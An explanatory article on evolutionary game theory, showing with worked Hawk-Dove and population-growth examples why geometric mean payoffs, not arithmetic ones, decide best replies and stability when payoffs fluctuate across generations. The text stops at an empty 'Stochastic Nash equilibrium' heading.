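# Why geometric rather than arithmetic mean payoffs decide best replies in evolutionary games with randomly fluctuating payoffs

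## What is a best reply when payoffs are constant?

Evolutionary game theory studies populations in which an individual's reproduction depends on both its own behaviour and the behaviour of the others it meets. A strategy is an inherited rule of behaviour, and its payoff is the average number of offspring that an individual using it has in one generation. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common, which changes the mix of opponents that everyone faces and therefore the payoffs. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price brought the approach into wide use with a 1973 article on animal fights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory* quotes a passage in which Maynard Smith credits Price with the idea.

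In evolutionary game theory, a best reply is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given population. The classical theory compares strategies by their arithmetic mean payoff, the ordinary probability-weighted average. But when payoffs vary at random from generation to generation and the variation affects everyone at once, a strategy's long-run success depends on its geometric mean payoff, because growth compounds over time. The geometric mean is the constant factor that would give the same long-run growth. Li, Feng and colleagues (2023) redefined equilibrium on that basis in *Noise-induced stochastic Nash equilibrium*. Their equilibria can have properties that no classical equilibrium has, because of how the classical theory handles averages.

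### The Hawk-Dove game

Maynard Smith and Price wanted to know why animals of the same species so often settle conflicts by posturing, roaring or pushing, without serious injury. The benefit to the species does not explain this restraint, because an animal that ignored the rules and killed its rivals should be able to spread its genes (Sigmund 2011, *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*).

In the Hawk-Dove game, two animals meet over a resource worth V offspring. A Hawk escalates until it wins or gets hurt. A Dove retreats as soon as its opponent escalates. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the whole resource and the Dove gets nothing, while two Doves share it. Two Hawks fight, and each has an even chance of gaining V offspring or losing C through injury, for an average payoff of (V − C)/2. The game is symmetric because both animals have the same two options and the payoffs depend only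 on what each does.

Stollmeier and Nagler (2018), in *Unfair and Anomalous Evolutionary Dynamics from Fluctuating Payoffs*, set V at 1 and C at 1.5. A Hawk that meets a Hawk then averages −0.25, which cannot be a number of offspring, so they also give every individual a background payoff large enough to keep the total positive. With a background payoff of 1, the payoff matrix, which lists what the row strategy earns against the column strategy, is:

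| | against Hawk | against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 0.75 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 1 | 1.5 |

The background payoff adds the same amount to every entry, so it does not affect which strategy does better against which.

Suppose animals in a large population meet in random pairs and a fraction h of them are Hawks, so each animal meets a Hawk with probability h. A Hawk earns 0.75h + 2(1 − h) = 2 − 1.25h on average, and a Dove earns h + 1.5(1 − h) = 1.5 − 0.5h. The two payoffs are equal when two thirds of the population are Hawks, and both are then about 1.17. Hawks earn more than Doves below that fraction and less above it. More generally, whenever the cost of injury C exceeds the value of the resource V, the payoffs are equal when h = V/C.

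The replicator rule describes how the population gets there. A strategy's share in the next generation is its present share, multiplied by its payoff and divided by the average payoff of the whole population:

h′ = h × (payoff to Hawk) / (average payoff)

If half the population are Hawks, they earn 1.375 and the Doves earn 1.25. The average is 1.3125, so the Hawks' share rises to 0.524 in the next generation. It reaches 0.544 in the generation after that and keeps rising towards two thirds in ever smaller steps. If 80 per cent are Hawks, they earn 1 and the Doves earn 1.1, so the Hawks' share falls to 0.784. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) sets out this version, which applies to separate generations. Many mathematicians prefer a continuous version, in which a strategy's share grows at a percentage rate equal to the gap between its payoff and the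 population average.

### Why mixing never beats both pure strategies

Hawk and Dove are pure strategies: an animal with either one always does the same thing. A mixed strategy is a rule by which each individual chooses among the pure strategies with fixed probabilities, for instance Hawk with probability one half. An animal that plays Hawk with probability p, in a population where Hawk turns up with frequency h, earns

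p(2 − 1.25h) + (1 − p)(1.5 − 0.5h).

For any given h this is a weighted mean of two fixed numbers, with p as the weight. If one plots payoff against p, the result is a straight line from the Dove payoff to the Hawk payoff. Three populations give three such lines:

| Own probability of playing Hawk | Against 1/2 Hawks | Against 2/3 Hawks | Against 4/5 Hawks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.10 |
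| 1/2 | 1.31 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.38 | 1.17 | 1.00 |

Under constant payoffs, expected payoff is a straight line in p, so it is highest at p = 0 or p = 1 unless the line is flat. Against a population of half Hawks, the only best reply is always to play Hawk, and against four fifths Hawks it is never to play Hawk. Against two thirds Hawks the line is flat, so every strategy, pure or mixed, is a best reply. An intermediate p therefore never does better than both ends.

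Whatever the payoffs are, if a mixed strategy is a best reply, then all the pure strategies it uses have the same payoff. Sigmund proves this by contradiction. Suppose one of those pure strategies had a lower payoff than the mixture. Another would then have a higher payoff, because the mixture's payoff is the average of theirs. An animal that played only that other strategy would do better than the mixture, so the mixture would not be a best reply. A mixed strategy can also never be the only best reply, since each pure strategy it uses is just as good.

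### Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability

In a symmetric game, a Nash equilibrium is a strategy that is a best reply to itself. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, call it strict if every other strategy does worse against it. Neither pure strategy in the Hawk-Dove game is a Nash equilibrium. A lone Dove among Hawks earns 1 while the Hawks earn 0.75, and a lone Hawk among Doves earns 2 while the Doves earn 1.5. Playing Hawk with probability two thirds is a Nash equilibrium, but not a strict one, because every other strategy also earns 1.17 against it. A strict Nash equilibrium is always pure because a player's payoff is a straight-line function of the probability of playing Hawk.

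It also limits the number of mixed equilibria. The payoffs to Hawk and to Dove are straight lines when plotted against h, and two different straight lines cross at most once. A game with two strategies therefore has at most one equilibrium that uses both, unless the two always earn the same.

An equilibrium that is not strict looks fragile. In a population of animals that all play Hawk two thirds of the time, a mutant that always plays Hawk loses nothing while it is rare. To deal with such cases Maynard Smith and Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: a strategy that, once common, no rare mutant can invade when payoffs are constant. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, gave a definition that amounts to two conditions:

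- No mutant does better against the resident strategy than the resident does against itself. (This is the Nash condition.)
- If a mutant does equally well against the resident, then the resident does better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself.

The two-thirds mixture meets both. Against a mutant that always plays Hawk, it earns 0.83, while two such mutants each earn 0.75 against each other. Against a mutant that always plays Dove, it earns 1.83, while two such mutants each earn 1.5. If the mutant plays Hawk with probability m, the resident's advantage in these encounters is 0.75(2/3 − m)², which is positive for every m other than two thirds.

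This protection is weak because it comes entirely from encounters with mutants, which are rare while mutants are rare. When one animal in a hundred is an always-Hawk mutant, the residents are ahead by less than a thousandth of an offspring per generation. A strict equilibrium is much more robust, because a mutant there gets a lower payoff than a resident would in nearly every encounter.

Mutants can easily invade some Nash equilibria. In the Stag Hunt, an example used in *Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sandholm, 2007), a hunter can catch a hare alone but needs a partner to catch a stag. Suppose hunting hare always yields a payoff of 2, while hunting stag yields 4 if the partner does the same and 1 otherwise. Always hunting hare and always hunting stag are then both strict Nash equilibria. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each hunter goes for stag with probability one third and both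 options yield an average of 2. This equilibrium fails the second condition because mutants that always hunt stag get 4 against each other, while the resident gets only 2.67 against them. Once a few such mutants are present, they do better than the residents and spread.

Nothing so far depends on whether individual animals mix. Two thirds of all moves will be Hawk if every animal plays Hawk two thirds of the time, or if the population is polymorphic, with two thirds always playing Hawk and the rest always playing Dove. Maynard Smith mentions both possibilities. Sigmund uses one symbol for a player's mixture and for the make-up of a population, which he admits is an abuse of notation. This does no harm when payoffs are constant and the population is very large, because an animal's payoff depends only on how often its opponents play Hawk. In finite populations, the distinction can matter. Nunn,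 Ortgiese and Rogers (2026), in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, let pure Hawks, pure Doves and mixers compete under constant payoffs, with chance affecting only who replaces whom. The mixers had an advantage over the pure types, but their probability of taking over stayed below one however large the population was.

### Three averages

The payoffs in these calculations are expected payoffs, and the word "expected" covers three separate averages.

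One average is over opponents. Each Hawk meets a particular animal, and if that animal is also a Hawk, the first either wins the fight or gets hurt. The payoff of 0.75 for Hawk against Hawk is already an average over winners and losers. In a population of a million, these chance differences largely cancel out, so the Hawks of that generation leave very nearly 2 − 1.25h offspring each.

Another average is over an individual's own randomising. Each carrier of a mixed strategy makes its own draw, so if the strategy prescribes Hawk with probability one half, close to half of its many carriers play Hawk in every generation. The carriers as a group therefore again receive close to the average payoff within one generation. Sandholm gives this kind of justification for using expected payoffs in biology, writing that in a large population "expected reproductive success is what matters".

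The remaining average is over states of the environment. If the resource is worth more in wet years than in dry ones, the payoff matrix changes from year to year. The usual practice is to replace it with its mean. Hofbauer and Sigmund, for example, define an entry of the matrix as the payoff "or, if this is a random variable, its expected value". This is sound for the luck of a fight but not obviously for the weather, because no generation lives through the average year, and a larger population doesn't average out a drought that affects every member.

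A shared fluctuation is a random change in payoffs that affects all individuals of a generation alike, such as a harsh winter. In an example from *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (Okasha 2011), a single coin toss decides whether all carriers of a strategy leave one offspring each or nine. Individual risk, such as the danger of meeting a predator, affects each individual independently. With a separate coin toss for each carrier, a large number of carriers would average very nearly five offspring each.

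Okasha describes a model by the biologist John McNamara and the economist Arthur Robson that keeps the arithmetic mean for individual risk, averaging a strategy's payoff over all its carriers within each state of the environment. The dispute is only about how to combine those averages across states. Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*, point out that if there is only one state, the arithmetic and geometric means over generations are the same. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, likewise found that in a fixed environment selection favours the type with the most expected offspring. The classical best reply is therefore correct for a large population whose payoff matrix stays constant. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Stability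 in Stochastic Environments*, call that constancy a key assumption of the classical theory, and see no prior reason to accept it when the environment is random, unless the fluctuations are small enough to neglect.

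## Why does long-run growth follow the geometric mean?

Population growth compounds because each generation's growth applies to the population the last one left. If the carriers of a strategy double in one generation and triple in the next, there are then six times as many of them. If a population shrinks by 40 per cent, it must grow by 67 per cent in the next generation to recover, so growth of 50 per cent is not enough.

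Stollmeier and Nagler illustrate this with a population whose growth factor switches between 0.6 and 1.5. One bad and one good generation, in either order, multiply the population by 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. The constant factor with the same effect over two generations is the geometric mean, √0.9 ≈ 0.949, so the population shrinks by about 5 per cent per generation even though the arithmetic mean of the two factors is 1.05. A population whose growth factor switches between 1 and 1.1 has the same arithmetic mean but grows by almost 5 per cent per generation.

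When good and bad generations strictly alternate, multiplying their growth factors shows that long-run growth follows the geometric mean. Random factors require one more step, because good and bad generations may not occur in equal numbers.

### From a product to an average

Autzen and Okasha (2022), in *On geometric mean fitness*, derive the result for a large population of identical, asexual individuals with separate generations and no limit on growth. Let W be the average number of surviving offspring per individual in a given generation. It varies with the environment, independently from one generation to the next and always with the same probabilities. If the population starts at size N₀, its size after t generations is

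Nₜ = N₀ × W₀ × W₁ × … × Wₜ₋₁

Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

ln Nₜ = ln N₀ + ln W₀ + ln W₁ + … + ln Wₜ₋₁

Subtracting ln N₀ and dividing by t gives the average growth of ln N per generation:

(ln Nₜ − ln N₀) / t = the average of ln W over the t generations

By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent draws from the same distribution converges to its expected value. The right-hand side therefore converges to E(ln W), the probability-weighted average of ln W. This is the long-run growth rate, and its exponential is the geometric mean of W.

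If the growth factors 0.6 and 1.5 are equally likely, their logarithms are −0.511 and 0.405. The average of these logarithms is −0.053, and its exponential is 0.949, as in the alternating case. By the law of large numbers, the ordinary average of the factors also settles, at 1.05, but it does not determine the population's size because growth factors multiply rather than add.

The average logarithm takes time to settle near its expected value of −0.053. After 100 generations its standard deviation is still about 0.046, so a lucky population can easily be larger than it was at the start. After 1,000 generations the standard deviation falls to about 0.014.

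### How the expected size can grow while most populations shrink

The expected size of this population grows by 5 per cent per generation, because the expected value of a product of independent factors is the product of their expected values. After 100 generations the expected size is 1.05 to the power of 100, or about 131, times the starting size. The typical population, with 50 good generations and 50 bad ones, ends at 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.005, times the starting size.

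Two generations are enough to show how both can be true. There are four equally likely histories, and they multiply the population by 2.25, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.36. The average is 1.1025, which is exactly 1.05 squared, but three of the four populations have shrunk. Over 100 generations the contrast is much starker:

| Good generations out of 100 | Final size, as a multiple of the start | Chance of at least this many good generations |
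|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005 | 54% |
| 56 | 1.3 | 14% |
| 62 | 307 | 1% |
| 71 | 1.2 million | 0.0016% |

Swapping one bad generation for a good one multiplies the final size by 2.5. A population with 60 good generations ends up at 49 times its starting size, about 9,500 times larger than the typical population. One with only 40 ends up at about 1/9,500 of the typical size, but this barely lowers the average because the typical size was already close to zero. More than half of the expected size comes from histories with at least 71 good generations, which make up about one in 60,000 histories.

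Sober (2001), in *The Two Faces of Fitness*, suggests imagining a very large number of populations that all follow the same rule. Almost all die out and a few become huge, and the average size across all the populations grows. He also gives a more extreme case, in which a population of 10 has an even chance each year of tripling or going extinct. After three years it is extinct with probability 7/8 and numbers 270 with probability 1/8. Its expected size is 33.75, more than three times its starting size.

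An average over many imaginary populations is a poor predictor of what will happen to one real population, and it becomes less accurate over longer periods. After 1,000 generations with growth factors of 0.6 and 1.5, the expected population is more than 10²¹ times its starting size, but the chance that the population has grown at all is about one in 7,000.

This depends on all individuals sharing the same fluctuation. If each individual instead drew one of the two factors independently, a large population would grow by close to 5 per cent in every generation, and its typical size would match its expected size.

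### How much does variance cost?

The geometric mean is always below the arithmetic mean when payoffs vary, and a simple formula gives the approximate gap. Write W as its arithmetic mean μ plus a deviation d. If d is small compared with μ, then

ln W = ln μ + ln(1 + d/μ) ≈ ln μ + d/μ − d²/(2μ²)

Now average over environments. The deviations average to zero, so the middle term disappears, and the average of d² is the variance σ². This leaves

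E(ln W) ≈ ln μ − σ²/(2μ²)

Taking the exponential, and again assuming that the correction is small, gives

geometric mean ≈ μ − σ²/(2μ)

The geometric mean is roughly the arithmetic mean minus the variance divided by twice the arithmetic mean. Factors of 0.6 and 1.5 have an arithmetic mean of 1.05 and a variance of 0.2025, so the formula gives 1.05 − 0.2025/2.1 = 0.954. The exact value is 0.949.

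Stearns (2000), in *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)*, calls this the most widely used approximation of the geometric mean. He cites a 1969 test of five such formulas on 233 series of stock values, each 60 periods long, in which all five had errors well below 1 per cent. The formula does worse when payoffs vary more, and especially when the variation comes from rare disasters:

| Possible factors | Arithmetic mean | Approximation | Exact geometric mean |
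|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 1.1, equally likely | 1.05 | 1.049 | 1.049 |
| 0.6 or 1.5, equally likely | 1.05 | 0.954 | 0.949 |
| 1 or 4, equally likely | 2.5 | 2.05 | 2.00 |
| 1.1 with probability 0.9, 0.3 with probability 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.992 | 0.966 |
| 0 or 3, equally likely | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

In the fourth row, the formula predicts a decline of less than 1 per cent per generation, but the true figure is more than 3 per cent. The formula underestimates the decline because variance alone doesn't show that the deviations are lopsided, with one severe drop against many small gains. In the last row, the geometric mean is zero because a single factor of zero ends the population for good, however large the gains in other years.

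The correction in the formula is half the variance divided by the mean. Sober gives it as half the variance, which is right only when the mean is near one. In his own example, a type leaves one or three offspring with equal probability, so the mean is 2 and the variance is 1. Subtracting half the variance from the mean gives 1.5, while the full formula gives 1.75 and the exact geometric mean is 1.73.

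The approximation shows that a strategy with a lower average payoff can grow faster if its payoffs are steadier. A strategy that always earns 0.95 will in the long run outgrow one that earns 0.6 or 1.5, even though its arithmetic mean is about 10 per cent lower.

### Who found this first?

Biologists have usually credited the idea to one of several articles from the 1950s and 1960s. Stearns looked for its origin and found an earlier version in a 1738 paper on risk by the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who valued a gamble by the geometric mean of the fortunes it could lead to. It seemed to Stearns that later authors thought the idea too obvious to need a source.

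In 1955, Everett Dempster presented an early biological model of two inherited types in a very large population whose reproduction varies at random between generations. *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (2008) cites Dempster, and later work by Richard Levins and Dan Cohen, for the finding that such populations grow at their geometric mean rate when the variation affects the whole population.

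Haldane and Jayakar (1963), in *Polymorphism due to selection of varying direction*, asked when fluctuating selection can keep two versions of a gene in a population. They considered a large, randomly mating population whose members carry two copies of the gene, with a recessive version that has an effect only in individuals with two copies of it. If everyone else's reproduction is set at 1, both versions persist when the reproduction of these recessive individuals has an arithmetic mean above 1 and a geometric mean below 1. Factors of 0.6 and 1.5 meet both conditions.

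Which mean matters depends on how common the recessive version is. When nearly all individuals are recessive, gains and losses compound as usual, so the recessives lose ground if their geometric mean is below 1. When the recessive version makes up a small fraction q of all copies, only a fraction q² of individuals have two of them. If those individuals reproduce at rate w, q changes by only about q²(w − 1) in a generation. Changes this small nearly add up instead of compounding, so an arithmetic mean above 1 is enough for the recessive version to recover.

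In *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966), Cohen modelled an annual plant whose seeds either germinate, with a yield that depends on the year, or lie dormant in the soil, where some decay. He derived the germination fraction that maximises the long-run growth rate.

Suppose that a germinating seed yields 10 seeds in half of all years and none in the other half, and that a dormant seed survives to the next year with probability 0.8. If every seed germinates, the arithmetic mean growth factor is 5, the highest possible, but the population dies out in the first bad year. If none germinate, the number of seeds falls by a fifth every year. The geometric mean is highest, at about 1.47, when about 46 per cent of seeds germinate. The number of seeds then rises about fivefold in a good year and falls to about 0.43 of its former level in a bad one.

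In 1969 Cohen and the geneticist Richard Lewontin showed that the expected size of a population can be misleading. In one of their examples, which Sober retells, a population's yearly growth factor is 1.1 with probability 0.9 and 0.3 with probability 0.1. Its expected size rises by 2 per cent a year, but the population is virtually certain to go extinct.

These results mostly concern the growth of a single population, whereas natural selection depends on how types grow relative to one another. Gillespie (1973), in *Natural selection with varying selection coefficients*, analysed Dempster's two competing types exactly. In every generation, the ratio of their numbers is multiplied by the ratio of their payoffs. The logarithm of the ratio of their numbers is therefore a sum of random steps, and in the long run it drifts towards the type with the higher average log payoff. Gillespie concluded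 that selection favours the type with the higher geometric mean payoff. If the geometric means are equal, neither type takes over permanently, but after a long time the population consists almost entirely of one type or the other, with equal probability.

This also holds when the total population stays constant, because the replicator rule divides both types' shares by the same population average, which cancels out of their ratio. Whether the two types have their good years at the same time doesn't affect which one wins, although Gillespie found that it affects how widely their shares swing.

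Gillespie pointed out that selection can therefore lower a population's average reproduction. Suppose one type earns 0.6 or 1.5 with equal probability and the other always earns 1. The steady type takes over, and the population's arithmetic mean payoff falls from 1.05 to 1. Gillespie also showed that an earlier approximation by the geneticist Motoo Kimura, which compared types by their arithmetic means, left out a term that depends on the variance.

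### Is the geometric mean the definition of fitness?

In biology, fitness is how well a type is equipped to survive and reproduce. Philosophers of biology at first defined it as an expected number of offspring. From the late 1980s some of them, including Sober, argued that this definition fails when reproduction varies. Several proposed using the geometric mean in such cases, and some readers came to treat the geometric mean as the default definition.

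The philosophers Peter Takacs and Pierrick Bourrat criticised that habit in a 2022 article. Their main example compares a type that leaves five or six offspring per individual with one that leaves two or ten. The second has the higher arithmetic mean, 6 against 5.5, but the first has the higher geometric mean, 5.48 against 4.47. Starting from equal numbers, the first type makes up 88 per cent of the population after five good and five bad generations. They accepted that the geometric mean gives the right answer here, but made two points against giving it a special status.

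Their first point was that the logarithm of the geometric mean is the arithmetic mean of the logarithms of the growth factors, so the arithmetic mean of these logarithms predicts the outcome equally well. Their second point was that the geometric mean number of offspring suits only organisms with separate generations. For other organisms they preferred a continuous growth rate, the Malthusian parameter, which also makes it possible to compare populations measured over different periods. For instance, a population that grows by 20 per cent in 20 years is growing faster than one that grows by 25 per cent in 30 years.

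Autzen and Okasha agreed that philosophers had adopted the geometric mean too uncritically, but rejected both points. They called the first obviously true, but said it shows only that one must specify which quantity is being averaged. They replied to the second that models with overlapping generations have an equivalent of the geometric mean, the long-run growth rate. They also took the Malthusian parameter to be the logarithm of the *expected* growth factor, which gives the wrong answer in a fluctuating environment. For factors of 0.6 and 1.5, it is ln 1.05, or 0.049, which implies growth, but the long-run growth rate is −0.053.

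Takacs and Bourrat (2024), in *Context Matters*, answered that they had meant the average of the logarithms, and that nobody would use the logarithm of the expected factor for long-term predictions. In their example, good and bad years alternated strictly, with no randomness. They conceded that their original wording, which gave the outcomes "equal probability", had been misleading.

The dispute on this point was mostly about words, since the average of the logarithms is the same number whether one calls it the Malthusian parameter or the long-run growth rate. Sarkar (2024), in *What Is, and What Good Is, Fitness?*, also found more agreement than disagreement between the two sides. But he objected to their shared belief that separate generations are rare in nature, since annual plants and many insects, such as solitary bees, have them. The simple model therefore applies more widely than either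 side supposed.

Autzen and Okasha's more lasting contribution is their account of what makes a measure of fitness correct. They hold that no measure is right for every model. A measure is justified in a given model if no rare mutant can invade the highest-scoring type once that type is common. They take this standard from the biological literature and adopt it because, they argue, only such a type can be an endpoint of evolution.

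When crowding limits a population in an environment that does not fluctuate, one can rank types by their growth rate, which rewards early reproduction, or by their expected number of offspring over a lifetime, which ignores timing. Sido Mylius and Odo Diekmann found in 1995 that either ranking can identify the type that resists invasion, depending on whether crowding reduces the survival of the young, the survival of adults or the number of offspring that adults have.

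By the same standard, the geometric mean is the right measure for a large population with separate generations and shared fluctuations, though Autzen and Okasha warn that small populations and short periods may require a different measure. In Gillespie's model, each type's payoffs depend only on the environment, so one number per type is enough to predict which type wins. In a game, a type's payoff also depends on what the others play, so its geometric mean must be calculated against a particular resident population.

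## How does the geometric mean decide what counts as a best reply?

When payoffs fluctuate, you can test a strategy by adding a few mutants to a population that plays it and tracking the mutants' share over many generations. Biologists call this an invasion analysis. It requires only the replicator rule and the law of large numbers, and the outcome depends on geometric mean payoffs against the resident strategy.

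### The invasion test

Li and colleagues consider a game with two pure strategies whose payoff matrix A(t) changes at random from one generation to the next. Its entry aᵢⱼ(t) is what pure strategy i earns against pure strategy j in generation t. Nearly everyone plays a resident strategy R, which uses pure strategy 1 with probability r. A few mutants play another strategy M, which uses it with probability m. In generation t, a mutant that meets a resident earns on average

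wₜ(M, R) = m r a₁₁(t) + m(1 − r) a₁₂(t) + (1 − m) r a₂₁(t) + (1 − m)(1 − r) a₂₂(t)

The payoffs wₜ(R, R), wₜ(M, M) and wₜ(R, M) have the same form. If the mutants make up a share q of the population and individuals meet at random, the average payoffs are

payoff to mutants = q wₜ(M, M) + (1 − q) wₜ(M, R)

payoff to residents = q wₜ(R, M) + (1 − q) wₜ(R, R)

The replicator rule then gives the mutants' share in the next generation:

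q′ = q × (payoff to mutants) / (average payoff)

The residents' share, 1 − q, follows the same rule with the same average payoff. Dividing one equation by the other removes that average:

q′/(1 − q′) = q/(1 − q) × (payoff to mutants) / (payoff to residents)

While mutants are rare, q is close to zero and nearly every encounter is with a resident. The payoffs are then close to wₜ(M, R) and wₜ(R, R), so each generation multiplies the mutant-to-resident ratio by wₜ(M, R)/wₜ(R, R).

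By the same argument as for a growing population, the average change in the logarithm of this ratio per generation converges to

E ln w(M, R) − E ln w(R, R)

When mutants are rare among residents playing strategy R, their long-run growth rate relative to the residents is the logarithm of the mutants' geometric mean payoff against R, minus the logarithm of R's geometric mean payoff against itself. The mutants die out if this difference is negative and multiply until they are no longer rare if it is positive. The best reply to R is therefore the strategy with the highest geometric mean payoff against R.

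In *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, Smith, Doulcier and colleagues apply the test to the mutants alone, requiring the average logarithm of their growth factor to be above zero. This gives the same answer when crowding keeps the resident population within limits, because the residents' average log growth is then zero.

The comparison of geometric means began with Gillespie's two types, whose payoffs depended only on the environment. Proulx and Day (2001), in *What can Invasion Analyses Tell us about Evolution under Stochasticity*, describe how biologists began extending it in the late 1970s to cases where individuals affect one another's reproduction. Biologists at first used it without proof, but later mathematical work confirmed it for a variety of models.

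### A steady resident and a variable mutant

Suppose residents earn 2 against one another in every generation, and a rare mutant earns 5 or 0.5 against them with equal probability. The mutant has the higher arithmetic mean, 2.75, but its geometric mean is √(5 × 0.5) ≈ 1.58, which is below the residents' 2, so it dies out.

A good generation multiplies the mutant-to-resident ratio by 2.5, and a bad one divides it by 4. Together, one good and one bad generation multiply the ratio by 0.625, equivalent to a loss of about 21 per cent per generation. After ten of each, the ratio is less than 1 per cent of its original value. To keep pace with the residents, the mutant would have to earn 8 in good generations, because 8 × 0.5 = 2 × 2.

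The expected ratio nevertheless rises by 37.5 per cent per generation, because the arithmetic mean of 2.5 and 0.25 is 1.375. A few extremely lucky histories account for the increase, as they do for expected population size.

### Where each average belongs

The payoff wₜ(M, R) is an arithmetic mean over opponents and over the mutants' own random choices within one generation. The geometric mean is used only to combine these payoffs across generations.

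In the Hawk-Dove game with a background payoff of 1 and an injury cost of 1.5, let the value of the resource V be 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, instead of always 1. If the residents play Hawk two thirds of the time, the payoffs against them are:

| Strategy | When V = 0.5 | When V = 1.5 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Hawk | 0.83 | 1.50 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| Hawk with probability 2/3 | 0.92 | 1.42 | 1.17 | 1.14 |
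| Always Dove | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.16 |

All three strategies have the same arithmetic mean payoff, as they did when V was constant, so the two-thirds mixture is still a Nash equilibrium by that measure. But always playing Dove has a higher geometric mean payoff than the mixture, because a Dove's payoff depends less on V. Rare Doves gain on the residents by about 2 per cent per generation, so the mixture is no longer a best reply to itself when payoffs are compared by geometric mean.

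Taking logarithms of each animal's own result would be a mistake, because the luck of individual fights averages out within a generation.

The same order of averaging holds in much more complicated populations. *Darwinian fitness, its directional derivative, and Hamilton's rule for limited dispersal* covers populations that live in groups and contain several classes of individual. In these populations too, a mutant's fate depends on the long-term geometric mean of the expected number of copies that a typical mutant produces in one time step.

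### What the derivation assumes

Li and colleagues assume that generations do not overlap, so no individual can wait for a bad generation to pass before reproducing. They also assume that everyone in generation t faces the same payoff matrix A(t), and that all payoffs lie between two fixed positive limits. These limits exclude payoffs of zero, which have no finite logarithm, and prevent a very rare mutant from becoming common in a single generation.

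The matrices of different generations are independent draws from the same distribution. Within a generation, the four payoffs can be related in any way, so a wet year may raise all of them, or raise some and lower others. The invasion test requires only that the average logarithm settles at a fixed value over time, which also happens without independence in many environments where good years tend to follow good years.

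The assumption of an infinite population matters more. Proulx and Day explain that a mutant with a share of almost zero takes so long to become common that it goes through a representative mix of good and bad generations while still rare. In a finite population of N individuals, a single mutant already has a share of 1/N, and a run of good generations can make it common. If the mutant's payoff is 5 or 0.5 and the residents' payoff is 2, eight good generations in a row, which have a probability of 1 in 256, would take the mutant from one in a thousand to about 60 per cent of the population, provided its payoffs did not change as it spread. In Proulx and Day's simulations, predictions based on the geometric mean were more accurate in larger populations.

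Smith and colleagues point out that the test also does not account for the chance extinction of new mutants. A mutation starts in one individual, which may leave no offspring even if its expected number is high, so a higher geometric mean makes invasion possible but does not guarantee it. Haldane calculated in 1927 that, in a constant environment, a mutant with a small advantage s escapes early extinction with a probability of about 2s. A mutant with a 5 per cent advantage therefore succeeds about one time in ten.

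### Invasion is not the same as takeover

In Gillespie's model, a type that can increase when rare eventually takes over, because its payoffs don't depend on how common it is. In a game, payoffs depend on the mix of opponents, which changes as the mutant spreads. Under constant payoffs, for example, Doves can invade a population of Hawks but cannot replace them. In the Stag Hunt, rare stag hunters cannot invade a population that hunts hare, but they would take over if more than a third of the population switched at once.

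Norman (1975), in *An Ergodic Theorem for Evolution in a Random Environment*, proved a result for a case where two types can each invade the other. He considered a gene with two versions, A and B, in an infinite, randomly mating population whose members each carry two copies. AB individuals always have a payoff of 1, while the payoffs of AA and BB individuals fluctuate. When A is common, nearly every carrier of B is AB, so B can spread if the geometric mean payoff of AA individuals is below 1. Likewise, A can spread when B is common if the geometric mean payoff of BB individuals is below 1.

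Norman showed that if both geometric means are below 1, neither version disappears. The frequency of A keeps fluctuating, but its probability distribution settles into the same form wherever the population started.

Suppose AA individuals earn 0.6 or 1.5 with equal probability and BB individuals always earn 0.9. The arithmetic mean payoffs are 1.05 for AA, 1 for AB and 0.9 for BB. If payoffs were constant at those values, A would take over. But the geometric mean for AA is 0.949, so B can invade when it is rare, and both A and B persist.

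### Stability with probability close to one

If payoffs are constant, a mutant that does worse than the residents loses share every generation while it is rare. When payoffs fluctuate, a run of favorable ones can increase the mutant's share, however small it is at the start, so a definition of stability has to allow some risk that the mutant spreads.

In their 2025 review, Li and colleagues call an equilibrium share stochastically locally stable if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that a population that starts within δ of the equilibrium converges to it with probability at least 1 − ε. Starting close enough to the equilibrium therefore makes the risk that the population fails to converge as small as one likes.

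The mutant that earns 5 or 0.5 against a resident's 2 has a payoff ratio of 2.5 or 0.25. Raised to the power 0.365, these two values have an arithmetic mean of 1, so the ratio of mutants to residents, raised to the same power, behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. The gambler has at most a one in ten chance of ever turning one pound into ten. Likewise, as long as mutants are rare enough for encounters among them not to matter, the chance that the ratio of mutants to residents ever rises K-fold is at most 1/K^0.365.

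| Mutants' starting share | Chance of ever reaching 1% of the population |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | at most 19% |
| 1 in a million | at most 3.5% |
| 1 in a billion | at most 0.3% |

According to the review, Xiu-Deng Zheng and colleagues used this idea in 2017 to define a stochastic counterpart of the ESS. A strategy is stochastically evolutionarily stable, or SES, if a mutant share of zero is stochastically locally stable when everyone else plays that strategy. Once such a strategy is common, it resists any rare mutant with probability close to one. Li and colleagues describe this as resistance to "at least any slightly perturbed strategy", but their formal condition covers every alternative, however different.

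Researchers have used a similar definition outside matrix games. *Protected polymorphisms and evolutionary stability of patch-selection strategies in stochastic environments* (2014) models how individuals divide themselves among patches of habitat whose quality fluctuates. It calls a strategy evolutionarily stable if every rare competitor has a negative long-run growth rate, so a strategy that only ties with a competitor doesn't qualify. Resistance to invasion doesn't guarantee that a population will ever reach the strategy, and the paper treats whether evolution can get there by small mutational steps as a separate question.

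### Stochastic Nash equilibrium

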